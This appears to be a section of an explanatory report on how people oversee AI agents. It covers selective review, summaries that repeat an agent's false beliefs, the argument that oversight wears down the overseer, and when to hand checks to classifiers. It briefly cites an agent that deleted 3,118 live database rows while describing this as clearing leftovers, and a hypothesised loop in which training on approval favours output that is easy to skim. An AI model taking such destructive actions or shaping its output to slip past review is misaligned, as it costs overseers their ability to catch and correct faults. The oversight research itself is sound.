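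*EviSearch* (2026) measured the effect of selective human review in a related task, in which AI agents extract clinical-trial results into tables. The system queued entries for review when the agents disagreed. The queue held 15.6% of the entries and 40% of the errors. Reviewing it raised accuracy from 91.7% to 95.2%, compared with 93.0% for reviewing the same number of entries at random, so the choice of what to review accounted for more than half of the gain. However, the figure for random review is what reviewers would achieve if they corrected every error they saw. If they corrected only half of the errors in the queue, accuracy would reach about 93.5%.

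In experiments on agents' work, better displays have improved speed more than detection. Microsoft's redesigned display made people faster and more confident but didn't help them catch more wrong answers. Speed is still valuable to a team with more trajectories than it can read. If a tool cut the reading time per trajectory from 30 minutes to 10 and detection fell from 50% to 30%, reviewers would find 80% more faults per hour. But the additional faults they missed would probably be subtle ones, so the team should test the tool on planted subtle faults before adopting it.

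Summaries can also repeat the agent's mistakes. At step 140 of the billing run, the agent wrote that it was clearing leftovers. A language model asked to summarise the run might reasonably write "removed leftover test data and confirmed that all tests pass". The reviewer would then see the agent's false belief about the database presented as fact by an apparently independent source. Even Transect's labels can have this weakness, because it classifies the helper agents by the instructions they received, and Pilditch and colleagues warn that these may differ from what the helpers did.

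Structural facts are safer because they come from the tool call and its result, whatever the agent believed. An example is a line stating that the run deleted 3,118 rows from a database at a given address. A summary could put such facts first and keep the agent's explanations separate, so that a reviewer can compare the two. The links help only if people open them, and some participants in Microsoft's experiments did not.

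### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", which they see as a deeper problem than tiredness or poor displays. Overseeing an agent takes critical thinking, knowledge of the task and an up-to-date picture of what the agent is doing. Long use of automation weakens all three, because people get less practice at the work and less reason to engage with it. They think current products make this worse by having the same person use the agent, approve its actions and judge its safety, while showing far more text than anyone can follow.

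Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate agents using people's approval, and a tired person approves a simple, confident plan more readily than a long one with stated doubts. If developers treat that approval as a sign of good work, training will favour output that is easy to skim, which makes the next review more superficial. This could happen without anyone intending it. The hypothesis is plausible, but they don't show that the loop has occurred.

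Their proposals fall into six groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Reviewers record their own view before seeing the agent's; prompts ask what would change their mind |
| Decision design | Agents act freely within set limits; people review related changes as a batch; software checks what needs no judgement |
| Behavioural monitoring | Planted errors; tracking whether review time falls while approvals stay constant |
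| Training and exercises | People regularly do the task without AI |
| Workload and scheduling | Enforced breaks, rotation and shifts |
| Role design | Reviewers don't benefit from approving the work; employers drop targets that reward volume |

Mitchell and colleagues would combine several of these measures, because some, such as planted errors and separate roles, keep working when the reviewer's judgement slips. They acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the metric. For example, a reviewer who knows that the employer tracks review time can leave a trajectory open without reading it. Planted errors have a long track record in airports, but the evidence for enforced breaks is mixed.

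They answer three objections. The first is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as they happen, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The second objection is that better tools and explanations will solve the problem. They partly agree, but say that explanations can be wrong, that reading them takes attention reviewers are already losing, and that no display can fix an exhausting schedule. The third is that well-aligned agents won't need oversight. They reply that nobody has demonstrated such agents, that regulations require oversight now, and that training on people's preferences is unreliable if those people are poor judges.

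The argument is strongest for the loss of skill in the underlying work. An engineer who stops repairing billing software will eventually find it harder to recognise a bad repair. The argument is weaker for skill in reading, since radiologists become expert by reading thousands of images. Much of the evidence concerns students, chatbot users and people's own reports of how they feel, and little of it tracks how many faults the same overseers catch over months.

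### Moving routine checks to machines

Anthropic's classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than human testers did, which suggests that software should do such checks. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and recommend automated checks for anything that needs no judgement. But the faults left for the human reviewer are rarer and harder, and the reviewer gets less practice, so the detection rate will probably fall.

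Suppose a machine catches a share m of the faults, and people then review everything it passes. If their detection rate falls from s to s′ because of the change, the combination catches more than people alone when

m + (1 − m)s′ > s

If people's detection rate fell from 50% to 30%, the machine would need to catch at least 29% of the faults to make up for it. A machine that caught 89%, as Anthropic's classifier did, would raise the total to 92%. But with one that caught only 19%, as auto mode did in Ji and colleagues' tests with vaguer requests, the total would fall to 43%, below the 50% that people caught alone. These figures assume that people are no more likely to miss the faults that the machine missed. If people could read only a few trajectories, their decline would matter much less, and even the weak machine would be an improvement.

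The best checks to automate are therefore those that someone can state exactly. A rule that blocks any deletion from the live database would have stopped step 140 without anyone having to remember step 61. It's hard to write a rule that detects whether the agent misunderstood a customer's complaint, so people should keep doing that kind of check, along with enough of the underlying work to stay good at it. An engineer who repairs billing code without an agent one day a month spends about 5% of their working time staying in practice.
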